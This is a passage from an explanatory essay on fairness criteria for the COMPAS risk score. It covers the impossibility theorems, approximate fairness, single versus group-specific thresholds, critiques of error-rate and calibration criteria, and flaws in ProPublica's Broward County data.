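### How close can a score come?

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people would insist on in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But this leaves open how close to equal or perfect they must be. With a tolerance of a few percentage points, a score may be able to meet all three conditions even when base rates are quite different.

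In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have if each measure had to be equal between them within a given tolerance. They divided each rate into 100 steps. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when the three measures had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by 10 points. With a 5-point tolerance, many combinations were possible when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. More were possible when the base rates were close to 50%, as they are in Broward County.

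A score might still meet this standard despite the 12-point gap in Broward. White defendants had a false positive rate of 23.5%, a false negative rate of 47.7% and a PPV of 59.1%. If those results stayed the same, a label with a false negative rate of 52.5% and a PPV of 64% for Black defendants would have a false positive rate of 28.3% for them. All three differences between the groups would be just under the 5-point limit. But the equation shows only that these numbers are consistent, not that any threshold on the COMPAS scores would produce them.

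A similar gap weakens the evidence from Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data. They used five datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and US census records. For each one, they tested whether some selection of people could meet all three conditions within a small margin without lowering the PPV. This was possible for at least one selection size in 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. Base rates near 50% again helped. A 21-point gap between racial groups in travel time to work still allowed many fair selections, while an 18-point gap between rural and urban students in a German exam, where the overall rate was only 11%, allowed none.

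However, the program that searched for these selections knew everyone's outcome, while a lender or a court has to choose before the outcome happens. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that can make such selections remains an open problem. Their results are good evidence that the theorems don't rule out approximate fairness, but much weaker evidence that a usable score would achieve it.

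If the third measure is accuracy instead of PPV, most of the conflict disappears. Accuracy is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), so two groups with the same error rates differ in accuracy only by the base-rate gap times the difference between FPR and FNR. Bell and colleagues derived the share of all possible pairs of error rates that remain available when each measure may differ by γ and the base rates differ by ε:

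4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

For a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 12 points, the share is about 97%. That offers limited reassurance because equal accuracy is a weak requirement. COMPAS was about 64% accurate for Black defendants and 67% accurate for white defendants, but its false positive rates for the two groups differed by 21 points.

### Keeping calibration and one error condition

Another option is to insist on calibration and give up one of the balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that this is sometimes possible, though it has a drawback. They plot y, the average score of people without the outcome, on the horizontal axis and 1 − x, the average shortfall from a perfect score among people with the outcome, on the vertical axis. A group's calibrated scores all lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, where p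 is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, so calibrated scores can meet both balance conditions only when prediction is perfect, as the theorem states. But points on the two lines can share one coordinate, which means calibrated scores can still meet one of the conditions.

Pleiss and colleagues match one error rate across two groups by making the score worse for the group with the lower rate. Their method picks a random fraction α of that group and replaces each person's score with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the base rate is the correct average for a random sample of the group. Increasing α raises the group's error rate until it matches the other group's. If the other group's score can't be improved, no calibrated way to match the rates has lower error.

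Pleiss and colleagues were unhappy with their own solution because it helps nobody in the disadvantaged group and takes accurate predictions away from members of the other group at random. When they tried it on income data, matching the false negative errors of men and women widened the difference in false positives. On heart disease data, the groups were already nearly equal on a weighted cost that combined the two kinds of error, so there was little for the method to correct.

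The method failed altogether on the COMPAS scores. A simplified version of the Broward data shows why. In this version, each defendant's score is the re-arrest rate for their race and risk category, so a Black defendant in the higher-risk category scores 0.63 and a white defendant in the low category scores 0.29. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants then average 0.48 and white defendants 0.36. To raise the white average, the method replaces white defendants' scores with their base rate of 0.39, but replacing all of them would raise the average only to 0.39. Reaching 0.48 would require α, the probability of replacing a white defendant's score, to be about 3.4, and a probability can't exceed 1.

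Trying to equalize the other kind of error fails for the same reason, with the races reversed. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the most useful change would be to improve predictions for the group with larger errors, by collecting more data or better features.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise called FAIM, a method that lets the user decide how much weight to give calibration and each of the two balance conditions. It moves the scores towards that compromise using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another. This makes the trade-off explicit, which could help an organisation with conflicting legal duties, though someone still has to choose the weights.

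### Different thresholds for different groups

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is about scores, and a court could keep a calibrated score while using a different threshold for each group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar with showing that a score can be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates.

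In Flores and colleagues' tables of the Broward County data, 22% of white defendants with no new arrest scored 5 or more. Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 42% scored 5 or more and 14% scored 8 or more. Raising the threshold for Black defendants to somewhere between 5 and 8 would therefore bring the two groups' false positive rates close together. Since the score ranks people about equally well within each race, the false negative rates would probably move closer too.

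The conflict is now in the labels, though. By Chouldechova's equation, a Black defendant labeled "high risk" would have a greater chance of re-arrest than a white defendant with the same label. Two people with the same score of 6, and about the same chance of re-arrest, could also get different labels because of their race. Green (2021) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that explicitly setting a higher threshold for Black defendants would in many cases violate United States law against disparate treatment.

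Someone who cares more about what labels mean might use the same freedom to make each label mean the same thing in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) works out which pairs of re-arrest rates, one for flagged people and one for unflagged people, a decision rule can achieve from a calibrated score. Choosing a pair that is achievable in every group meets this goal. In Broward County this would matter most for the low-risk label, where the two races' re-arrest rates were furthest apart. By the equation, the whole difference between the groups then appears in their error rates.

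### Changing what the theorems take as given

All of this assumes that the outcome is yes or no and that the base rates are fixed. Recent work has relaxed both assumptions.

Elzayn and Goldin, who derived an identity linking these fairness violations to a score's accuracy, also give a counterexample for outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a model that can tell only whether it is above one half predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. Suppose also that group 1 makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and that group membership has no other connection with the outcome. Outcomes then average 0.70 in group 1 and 0.30 in the other group. Yet the predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction. Such cases are possible because an imprecise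 model's errors can be unrelated to group membership.

This example is unlikely to help much in court, because it needs a model whose information lines up neatly with the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns under fairly natural conditions, such as when one group's share rises steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome does.

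*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows base rates to change, because people adjust their behaviour to the rule that classifies them. The paper constructs rules that achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face quite different costs and the available evidence about them differs. Chouldechova's equation still holds, so unless such a rule makes no false positives, it must make the groups' base rates equal. That might be realistic for tax audits, where people know roughly what triggers an investigation. It seems less so for COMPAS, whose weights are secret and which scores many people on things they can't change, such as whether a parent went to jail.

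Green objects more broadly to taking the problem as given. The theorems apply to a decision about individuals at one moment, after unequal conditions have produced unequal base rates and before a high score leads to punishment. Green argues that researchers who consider only that moment end up choosing between two inadequate kinds of fairness. Even a perfect score, which would satisfy both, would not be enough. On ProPublica's figures, it would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, so a court that jailed everyone flagged would still jail Black defendants at a higher rate.

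Green proposes two responses. The relational response is to reduce the difference in base rates, by using education, welfare and housing policies to lower crime, and by decriminalising conduct that legislators originally outlawed to subjugate minorities. The structural response is to make a high score less harmful. Courts could detain fewer people before trial, or offer high-risk defendants support. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in recidivism. Algorithms might help with either response, for example by finding people whose criminal records are eligible for expungement.

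None of this refutes the mathematics, and Green accepts that the definitions conflict when decisions are about individuals in an unequal society. The relational response relies on equal base rates, one of the theorem's exceptions. The structural response corresponds to the other factor in Chouldechova's penalty formula, the difference between the long and short sentences. If that difference is a month instead of a year, the same 21-point gap in false positive rates adds an average of about six days, instead of 2.6 months, to the sentences of Black defendants with no new arrest.

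The people who choose a risk score usually control neither side. A county court can't equalize re-arrest rates before its next bail hearings, and it still has to set a threshold while it waits for housing or education policy to equalize them. It may have more say over what happens to people above the threshold, which makes the structural response the more practical of the two for a court that already uses COMPAS.

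## Do unequal error rates show that a score is unfair?

The impossibility theorems force a hard choice only if fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria. Several statisticians and philosophers think fairness does not require equal error rates. A group's error rates depend partly on how risk is spread among its members, so two groups can have different error rates even when a court treats people of equal risk the same way.

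Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of a new arrest is above 50%, and its risk estimates are correct. In group A, 50 people have an 80% risk and 50 have a 20% risk. In group B, 20 people have an 80% risk and 80 have a 20% risk. If outcomes match the risks exactly, the court gets these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have had a new arrest | 40 | 16 |
| Detained, would have had no new arrest | 10 | 4 |
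| Released, new arrest | 10 | 16 |
| Released, no new arrest | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 32 = 50% |

ProPublica found the same pattern in Broward County, with more false positives in one group and more false negatives in the other. In this example, the pattern appears even though the court never looks at group membership. Group A has more false positives because half its members are high-risk, and one in five of those would not have been arrested again.

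To equalize the false positive rates, the court would have to treat people with the same risk differently. It could also detain 12 of group B's low-risk people, which would raise that group's rate to 20%. Those 12 would go to jail while equally risky people in group A went home, and nobody in group A would be better off. Or it could release about 35 of group A's 50 high-risk people while still detaining all 20 in group B.

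Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues on philosophical grounds that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The example illustrates both points, since the court's original rule seems fair despite its unequal rates, and jailing 12 more people from group B makes the rates equal but the treatment worse.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) made the general statistical argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that the usual legal and economic tests of discrimination concern decisions at the margin, for example whether the least risky person a court detains is equally risky in each group. Error rates, however, average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, and it affected studies of human discrimination long before COMPAS.

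Their reason for using one threshold comes from costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, then detaining a person with risk r is worthwhile when r × b is greater than c, or

r > c/b.

If preventing one crime justifies detaining two people, the threshold is 50%. A court that doesn't use a single threshold could switch to one and prevent as much crime with fewer detentions. In the example, detaining group B's 12 low-risk people would prevent 2.4 new arrests on average, or one for every five people detained. Detaining high-risk people prevents one new arrest for every 1.25 people detained.

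Corbett-Davies and Goel applied this to the Broward data by estimating each defendant's risk of a new arrest for violence. In their data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were re-arrested for violence. Starting from a threshold of 25%, they calculated that the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates was to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these two numbers, but it also describes the white threshold as too strict, which makes sense only in the order given here.) White defendants with risks between 17% and 31% would then go to jail, while Black defendants with the same risks would go free. Releasing riskier Black defendants would mainly harm Black communities, if most violence happens between people who know each other.

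False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose prosecutors start to charge minor drug offences that mostly involve group A. This brings another 50 people from group A before the court, each with a 20% risk, and the court releases them all. The group's false positive rate drops from 20% (10 of 50) to 11% (10 of 90), even though the only change for the group is 50 extra prosecutions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found that developers can equalize error rates by using worse information about one group. Some researchers had hoped that requiring equal error rates would push developers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel gave ever larger sets of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rates of the two races matched only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better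 than guessing. By then, the Black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest ones.

The journal version, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), adds a medical example. Diabetes is somewhat more common among Asian Americans than among white Americans. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. Equalizing the rates would mean testing some people who don't need it and missing others who do. The paper also proves that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates. Legislators have nonetheless found the criterion attractive, and a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups.

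The diabetes example is convincing partly because the same person bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit. In a bail decision, the defendant loses their freedom and other people gain safety, so someone has to decide how much each counts. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as a lender's profit. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that if detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one, different thresholds might be justified. So their argument shows that unequal error rates can arise without unequal treatment, but the case for a single threshold also depends on the premise that errors do equal harm in every group.

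If that premise holds, the 45% and 23% false positive rates are poor evidence against COMPAS, since a roughly calibrated score with one threshold would produce such a gap whenever base rates differ. The gap between the sexes that Flores and colleagues had noticed is a clearer problem under the same approach. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that Broward women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that used one COMPAS threshold for both would hold women to a stricter standard. Adding sex to the formula would largely fix this, although some people object to any score that classifies defendants by sex.

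### People, coins and rooms

Testing a fairness criterion on COMPAS is hard because people disagree about whether COMPAS is fair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) uses an imaginary algorithm whose fairness is not in dispute. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better.

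Hedden then chooses the coins so that the two rooms have equal base rates, and supposes that they land exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
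| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

A perfectly fair algorithm can violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, so fairness doesn't require those ten. They include Northpointe's predictive parity as well as ProPublica's equal error rates. In Hedden's example, the algorithm makes more errors in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. It still satisfies the eleventh criterion, calibration, since coins labelled 0.75 land heads 75% of the time in either room.

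Hedden allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness, and thinks calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair. Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them. A city that worries about the effect of congestion charges on poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a court could keep a fair score and change the thresholds it uses, or a government could act on the conditions that make risk unequal. An unjust bail system in Broward County would therefore not by itself show that the COMPAS score is unfair.

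Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the coin case is the wrong kind of prediction. Tossing a coin many times reveals its bias, but a court can't release the same defendant many times and count the new arrests, so a tool like COMPAS has to rely on what similar people did. They imagine a car insurer that can set a driver's premium either from that driver's own record alone or from the records of many drivers, including people of similar age and the same sex. Many philosophers think the second practice fails to treat the driver as an individual and so needs a justification.

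That justification might be that the predictions prevent serious harm. But Viganò and colleagues argue that this justification may be acceptable only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that equalized odds could make it proportionate. On this view, Hedden has shown that some predictions can be fair while violating equalized odds, but not that COMPAS's predictions can.

This reply allows that fairness might require equalized odds, but gives little reason to think it does. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion makes the harm proportionate. In Hedden's second version of the example, the algorithm predicts something like recidivism from ordinary facts about people, and only the rooms are random. Such an algorithm could learn from other people's records and still violate every criterion but calibration, without treating anyone worse because of their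 room. Hedden concedes that rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect the coins, whereas race affects both how people live and what a questionnaire records about them. A stronger reply might start from that difference. Perhaps some criteria matter only for groups that have such a history and such effects.

The claim that fairness requires calibration can also be challenged. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that it's hard to see why algorithms should be different. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. If fairness requires nothing stronger than Spanning, much of the conflict in the theorems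 disappears.

### Error rates as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman agrees that unequal error rates don't amount to unfairness, but thinks they are still a reason to suspect it. She argues that predictive parity and error rates have different uses. A judge deciding what to believe about a high-scoring defendant needs the score to mean the same thing for each race. But fairness usually concerns how people act, and equal predictive values don't settle what the judge should do.

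Hellman prefers to use the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a tool produces many false positives for one group and many false negatives for another, it may be erring towards caution with the first and leniency with the second. On ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.6 times the false negative rate (45% to 28%). For white defendants, it was about half the false negative rate (23% to 48%).

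A difference in this ratio could mean that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, but it could also be harmless. In the two-group example at the start of this section, the ratio is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B, a bigger contrast than in Broward County, and nothing was wrong with the court's rule. But that example assumes the risk estimates are correct, which an investigator of a real tool doesn't know. A difference in the ratio seems to be a good reason to look into how a score works, but not enough to decide whether the score is fair. For COMPAS, it supports ProPublica's decision to investigate more strongly than it supports the conclusion that the score was biased.

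Hellman thinks that improving accuracy is the most promising remedy and that using race in the algorithm could help. Unstable housing, for example, might predict re-arrest better for white defendants than for Black defendants, so a formula that included each person's race could give housing weight only where it was informative. Hellman argues that US law does not forbid this as broadly as many developers assume, because not every use of a racial classification counts as treating people differently by race.

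### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Like error rates, calibration can't by itself show whether a score is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a lender can discriminate on purpose with a calibrated score, by ignoring information that would help creditworthy Black applicants.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for loans. Of the Black applicants, 80 live in Riverside and 20 in Hillside, and for white applicants the numbers are reversed. Each applicant has either a 5% or a 25% risk of default, and the lender would be able to tell which from their income and credit history. In Riverside, half the applicants of each race have the 5% risk, and in Hillside 90% do. The lender wants to lend to anyone with a risk below 10%.

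If the lender uses all the facts, it approves the safer applicants. If it uses only the neighbourhood, every applicant from Riverside gets a score of 15% and every applicant from Hillside gets 7%, so it approves everyone from Hillside and nobody from Riverside.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved using all the facts | 58 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Approved using neighbourhood only | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
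| Would repay, and approved using all the facts | 64% | 85% |
| Would repay, and approved using neighbourhood only | 21% | 81% |

The neighbourhood score is perfectly calibrated, because Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often, and it also satisfies predictive parity. But it excludes 40 creditworthy Black applicants in Riverside, along with 10 creditworthy white ones. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

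The change does show up in error rates here, since the gap in approvals among people who would repay grows from 22 points to 60. This gives some support to Hellman's view, but an auditor who saw only one of the two gaps could not tell how much of it came from ignored information and how much from real differences in risk.

The same thing can happen by accident. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a diabetes score whose developers had recorded Asian patients' age and weight inaccurately. Noisy data pull risk estimates towards the group's average, which in this case was well above the 1.5% threshold for testing. The score was still calibrated, but 97% of Asian patients were above the threshold instead of 81%.

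This weakens Flores and colleagues' defence of COMPAS, because a score that failed to separate low-risk Black defendants from high-risk ones could also pass their test. An outsider would have to check whether other available facts predict re-arrest among people with the same score, and whether using those facts would move more Black than white defendants below the threshold. The similar AUCs for the two races are mildly reassuring, but they can't show how a better score would have classified the defendants.

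### Prediction from an unequal past

All of these arguments largely accept recorded outcomes as accurate. Hellman cites Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) for the broader worry that any prediction of crime from existing information will reproduce past racial inequality in crime and arrests. Removing race from the inputs doesn't prevent this, and neither does replacing the algorithm with a judge, who must also predict from the past.

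Arrest rates can differ between groups because police treat them differently or because they offend at different rates, and the two cases call for different responses. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score trained on arrests will overstate their risk, and checking its calibration against arrests will not reveal the mistake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for drug offences and suggest predicting arrests for violence instead, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence is close to what victims report. If offending rates differ, perhaps because of poverty or earlier discrimination, the score may be accurate and still place the heaviest burden on the people society has already treated worst. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying such a pattern.

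Mayson's proposals are mostly about what courts do with risk. Mayson argues that legislators should specify which risks matter, and that a risk courts can't measure without racial distortion should not justify coercion. When a court can measure a risk reliably, it should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. In Broward County, these proposals count most clearly against detaining people because of their general recidivism score, since ProPublica's outcome for that score included minor offences as well as serious ones. They are more compatible with using a well-validated score for violence, or using COMPAS to decide who gets help with housing or addiction.

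Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a loose relationship to what happens to people, so a tool's harms depend on the organisation that uses it. One could accept this argument without settling which statistical criterion is right. A false positive rate of 45% is far worse in a county whose judges jail everyone with a high score than in one whose judges mostly ignore the scores. ProPublica's error rates don't show which of these Broward County more closely resembled, because they measure how often COMPAS wrongly flagged people, not how often judges detained people because of their scores.

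## How reliable are the Broward County data?

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used the same file of 7,214 people, which ProPublica had compiled from sheriff's, court and prison records. About one in seven should not have been in it. Northpointe and the other critics missed the mistake, which an economist found three years later by examining the dates.

### The extra 998 people

ProPublica's court records ended on April 1, 2016. Anyone who received a COMPAS score after April 1, 2014 therefore had less than two years of records, and a two-year study should leave all of them out. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted the people in the file by score date and found 998 scored after the cut-off, all of whom had a new arrest.

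They were there because of ProPublica's selection rule, which kept people who had either at least two years of records outside jail and prison or a new arrest within two years. Suppose two people get their scores in September 2014. Police arrest the first in January 2015, so that person stays in the file. The second has no arrest by April 2016, 19 months after being scored, and drops out. It seems sensible to treat them differently, since the first person's two-year outcome is already known and the second might still be arrested in month 20. But because only an arrest can settle the outcome early, the rule kept people scored this late only if they had been arrested again.

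Removing the 998 people leaves 6,216 in the file and reduces the number with a new arrest from 3,251 to 2,253, so the base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Two checks support the lower rate. Between 35% and 38% of the people scored in each quarter up to March 2014 had a new arrest, compared with 99% in the next quarter. Barenstein also estimated a two-year rate of 34% from the 10,331 people in the fuller file, using however many months of records each person had.

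These are the corrected counts by race:

| | Low (1 to 4) | Higher risk (5 to 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 375 | 969 | 1,344 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 314 | 330 | 644 |

And these are the rates before and after the correction:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
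|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New arrest despite a low score | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

The mistake can't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people with no new arrest, because it added only people with new arrests. It could have changed the false negative rate, which is calculated among people with new arrests, but barely did because the extra people had scores similar to the others. Of the extra people, 62% were in the higher-risk category, compared with 63% of the people who belonged in the file. The AUC hardly changes for the same reason.

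Of the 3,317 people with higher-risk scores, 623 were included in the data by mistake, and all 623 counted as correct predictions. Removing them lowers the positive predictive value from the 61% ProPublica reported to 52%. However, COMPAS does slightly better than before relative to flagging people at random, because the base rate fell by a larger proportion.

Correcting the error therefore leaves ProPublica's main evidence intact but weakens Northpointe's. The gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants grows from 4 percentage points to 6. If the true values were equal, chance would produce a gap as large as the original in about 5% of samples of this size, and one as large as the corrected gap in under 1%. Predictive parity was always approximate in Broward County, and it is less close in the corrected data. In both versions of the data, flagged Black defendants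 are more likely than flagged white defendants to have a new arrest.

The impossibility theorems still apply to the corrected data. The base rates are lower, but the odds of a new arrest are now 1.73 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, up from 1.63. By Chouldechova's equation, if the two groups had equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would also be 1.73 times as high for Black defendants.

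A smaller imbalance remains because ProPublica required two years outside custody only for people with no new arrest. Barenstein tried an earlier cut-off of January 15, 2014, which removes most of this difference, and the base rate was practically the same, at 36.3%.

### Names, places and missing cases

The records also contain matching errors that nobody can correct from the public files. ProPublica matched records by name and date of birth, and when it checked a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. That rate suggests about 270 mistakes among the 7,214 people in the data, and plausibly anywhere from 140 to 400. A wrong match can add a stranger's arrest to a defendant's record or leave out one of the defendant's own. Purely random mistakes would mostly add noise to the results, but the comparison between races could shift if mistakes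 were more common for one race, and ProPublica gave no breakdown by race.

It was also unclear which criminal case had prompted a given score. ProPublica looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment and set aside the 719 people for whom it found none. According to Barenstein, these people are missing from the analysis of general recidivism but not from the error-rate tables for violent recidivism. The last 756 people in ProPublica's numbering, a group that overlaps slightly with the first, are also missing, with no explanation. The numbering isn't chronological, so many of them had two full years of records. The county's own file also has oddities, such as very few scores from June and July 2013. The people scored in those months look much like everyone else, so this probably does little harm.

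The age column overstates how old people were when they were assessed, because ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, one to three years after the assessments. As a result, the regression in *Machine Bias* classed some people who were under 25 when they answered the questionnaire as 25 or older. This error matters to anyone modelling the scores because age was the strongest predictor of the score.

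The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a standard description of the file's contents and origins, notes that the charges come only from Broward County. A defendant who commits a burglary in neighboring Miami-Dade is therefore counted as not having reoffended. It is also unclear how the data treat people who moved to another state or died. These gaps make the recorded base rate too low, whereas the 998 extra people made it too high. No one knows the size of the first error, so we can't tell how far the two offset each other.

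### Who recorded what

The racial comparison depends on the sheriff's office's classification, and it is unclear from the datasheet whether defendants reported their own race or officers assigned it. Bao and colleagues cite research on officers' records elsewhere in which racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except people whom officers had designated as Black. If Broward's records are similar, the white group is less reliably classified than the Black group. The categories make this worse by treating "Hispanic" as a race, so a white Hispanic defendant could be recorded as either white or Hispanic, depending on who filled in the form.

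The files also lack most of what goes into a COMPAS score. They contain age, sex, charges and criminal history, but not the questionnaire answers. Some people have long records and low scores, and others have high scores with no prior offences and a non-violent charge. Without the answers, a researcher can't tell whether the questionnaire explains these scores, someone entered the wrong information, or ProPublica's search missed part of a person's history.

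Criminal history data are also distorted. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests showed only that a Black man had been living in the city, whereas three arrests for a white man suggested real trouble. A formula that counts arrests would treat the two men alike. COMPAS also includes a question about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, which leaves room for racial assumptions about what crime is and where it happens.

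### A follow-up that outlasts the case

Broward County used COMPAS mainly in decisions about release before trial, but ProPublica followed people for two years. Bao and colleagues object that this period includes arrests after the case had closed. Suppose a court releases someone in March and the case ends in September. If police arrest that person the following summer, ProPublica counts that arrest as recidivism, although the judge's decision in March was about the months before trial.

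ProPublica took the two-year period from Northpointe's own guide, so the data are a fair test of what the company said the score predicts, but a poorer test of how the county used it. The type of outcome also fits that use poorly. As Bao and colleagues note, US courts accept few reasons for detaining people before trial, chiefly to prevent flight and violent crime, while ProPublica's general recidivism measure includes misdemeanours. The journalists obtained the separate score for failure to appear in court but did not analyse it. Even that outcome would have needed careful interpretation, because people can miss court dates over work shifts, childcare and transport without trying to flee.

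### When an arrest stands in for an offence

The faults described so far concern how well the data record arrests. Most people who argue about COMPAS care about crimes, and using arrests to measure crimes raises the problem of label bias. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, warns that label bias can make an algorithm's measured fairness and accuracy differ substantially from their true values.

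In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how much unrecorded crime it would take to overturn the findings about COMPAS. They call people who reoffend without a new arrest "hidden recidivists". To keep the main analysis simple, they assume no false arrests and that police catch every Black defendant who reoffends. Neither assumption is realistic, so in practice the quantity they vary is best read as how much larger the share of hidden recidivists is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

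Their first result concerns calibration, the strongest point in COMPAS's favour. If about 7% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the score could fail a regression test like the one Flores and colleagues used, no matter which white defendants they were. At 4%, it could pass or fail depending on which defendants they were. In ProPublica's file, 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the 7% scenario means that police missed 7 of every 46 white defendants who reoffended, or 15%. The 4% scenario means they missed 9%.

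It seems quite possible that arrest data for some offences overstate how often Black people offend relative to white people. Fogliato and colleagues cite survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. If the same were true of drug cases in Broward, COMPAS would exaggerate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants.

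The paper's most striking number, 20 hidden recidivists, is less persuasive. That many were enough to make COMPAS fail a second test, which compares the races at each of the ten scores, but only if all 20 were white defendants with a score of 8, where the difference between the races was already largest. With a limit on how many could have the same score, the number rose to 30. Both numbers describe worst cases, which are unlikely to occur in practice. They are better evidence that passing a significance test means little than that COMPAS is badly calibrated.

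### What if both races reoffended equally often?

Fogliato and colleagues show that the gap in error rates in Broward could well widen if the true rates of re-offending were equal. A common reading of the impossibility theorems suggests instead that the gap would shrink or vanish, because it treats the gap as a by-product of unequal base rates.

The white recidivism rate would match the Black rate of 51% in ProPublica's original file if 296 white defendants with no new arrest had in fact reoffended. The effect depends on their scores. The table shows two possibilities, using ProPublica's counts. In the first, these 296 defendants have the same mix of scores as other white defendants with no new arrest. In the second, their scores resemble those of white defendants who were arrested again.

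| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, hidden recidivists score like people with no arrest | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| White, hidden recidivists score like people with an arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |

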